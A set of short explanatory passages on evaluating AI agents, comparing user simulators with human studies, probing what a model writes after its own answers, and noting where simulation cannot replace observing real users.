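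Suppose an airline wants to know whether its agent will solve as many problems for passengers as it does in testing. To find out, it needs a simulator and some people; the agent's own follow-up rate wouldn't help. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The airline should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same.

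The probe, run with both greedy decoding and sampling, is the right way for a developer to check whether a new stage of post-training has changed what a model writes after its own answers. A simulated customer would instead test the quality of those answers.

Another developer may want one model to write both sides of a set of training conversations. If their software opens a bare user header after each answer, as the multi-turn version of Magpie does, the model's follow-up rate at the same temperature is directly relevant, although it doesn't measure whether the conversations are good training data. If the software prompts the model to play a user, the developer should evaluate the model with that prompt.

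Researchers who want to know whether an assistant can predict how a particular passenger will answer an offer should ask it for a prediction and compare that with the passenger's actual answer. A simulator can resemble passengers in general and still be wrong about this one, and a generated user turn can count as a genuine follow-up in the probe even if this passenger would never have sent it.

Neither method can replace observing real users when the question is, for example, how lawyers work with a legal research assistant. Naous and colleagues see simulation as an efficient way to find flaws that affect many users, but they think researchers need to work with real experts in fields such as law, creative writing and science.
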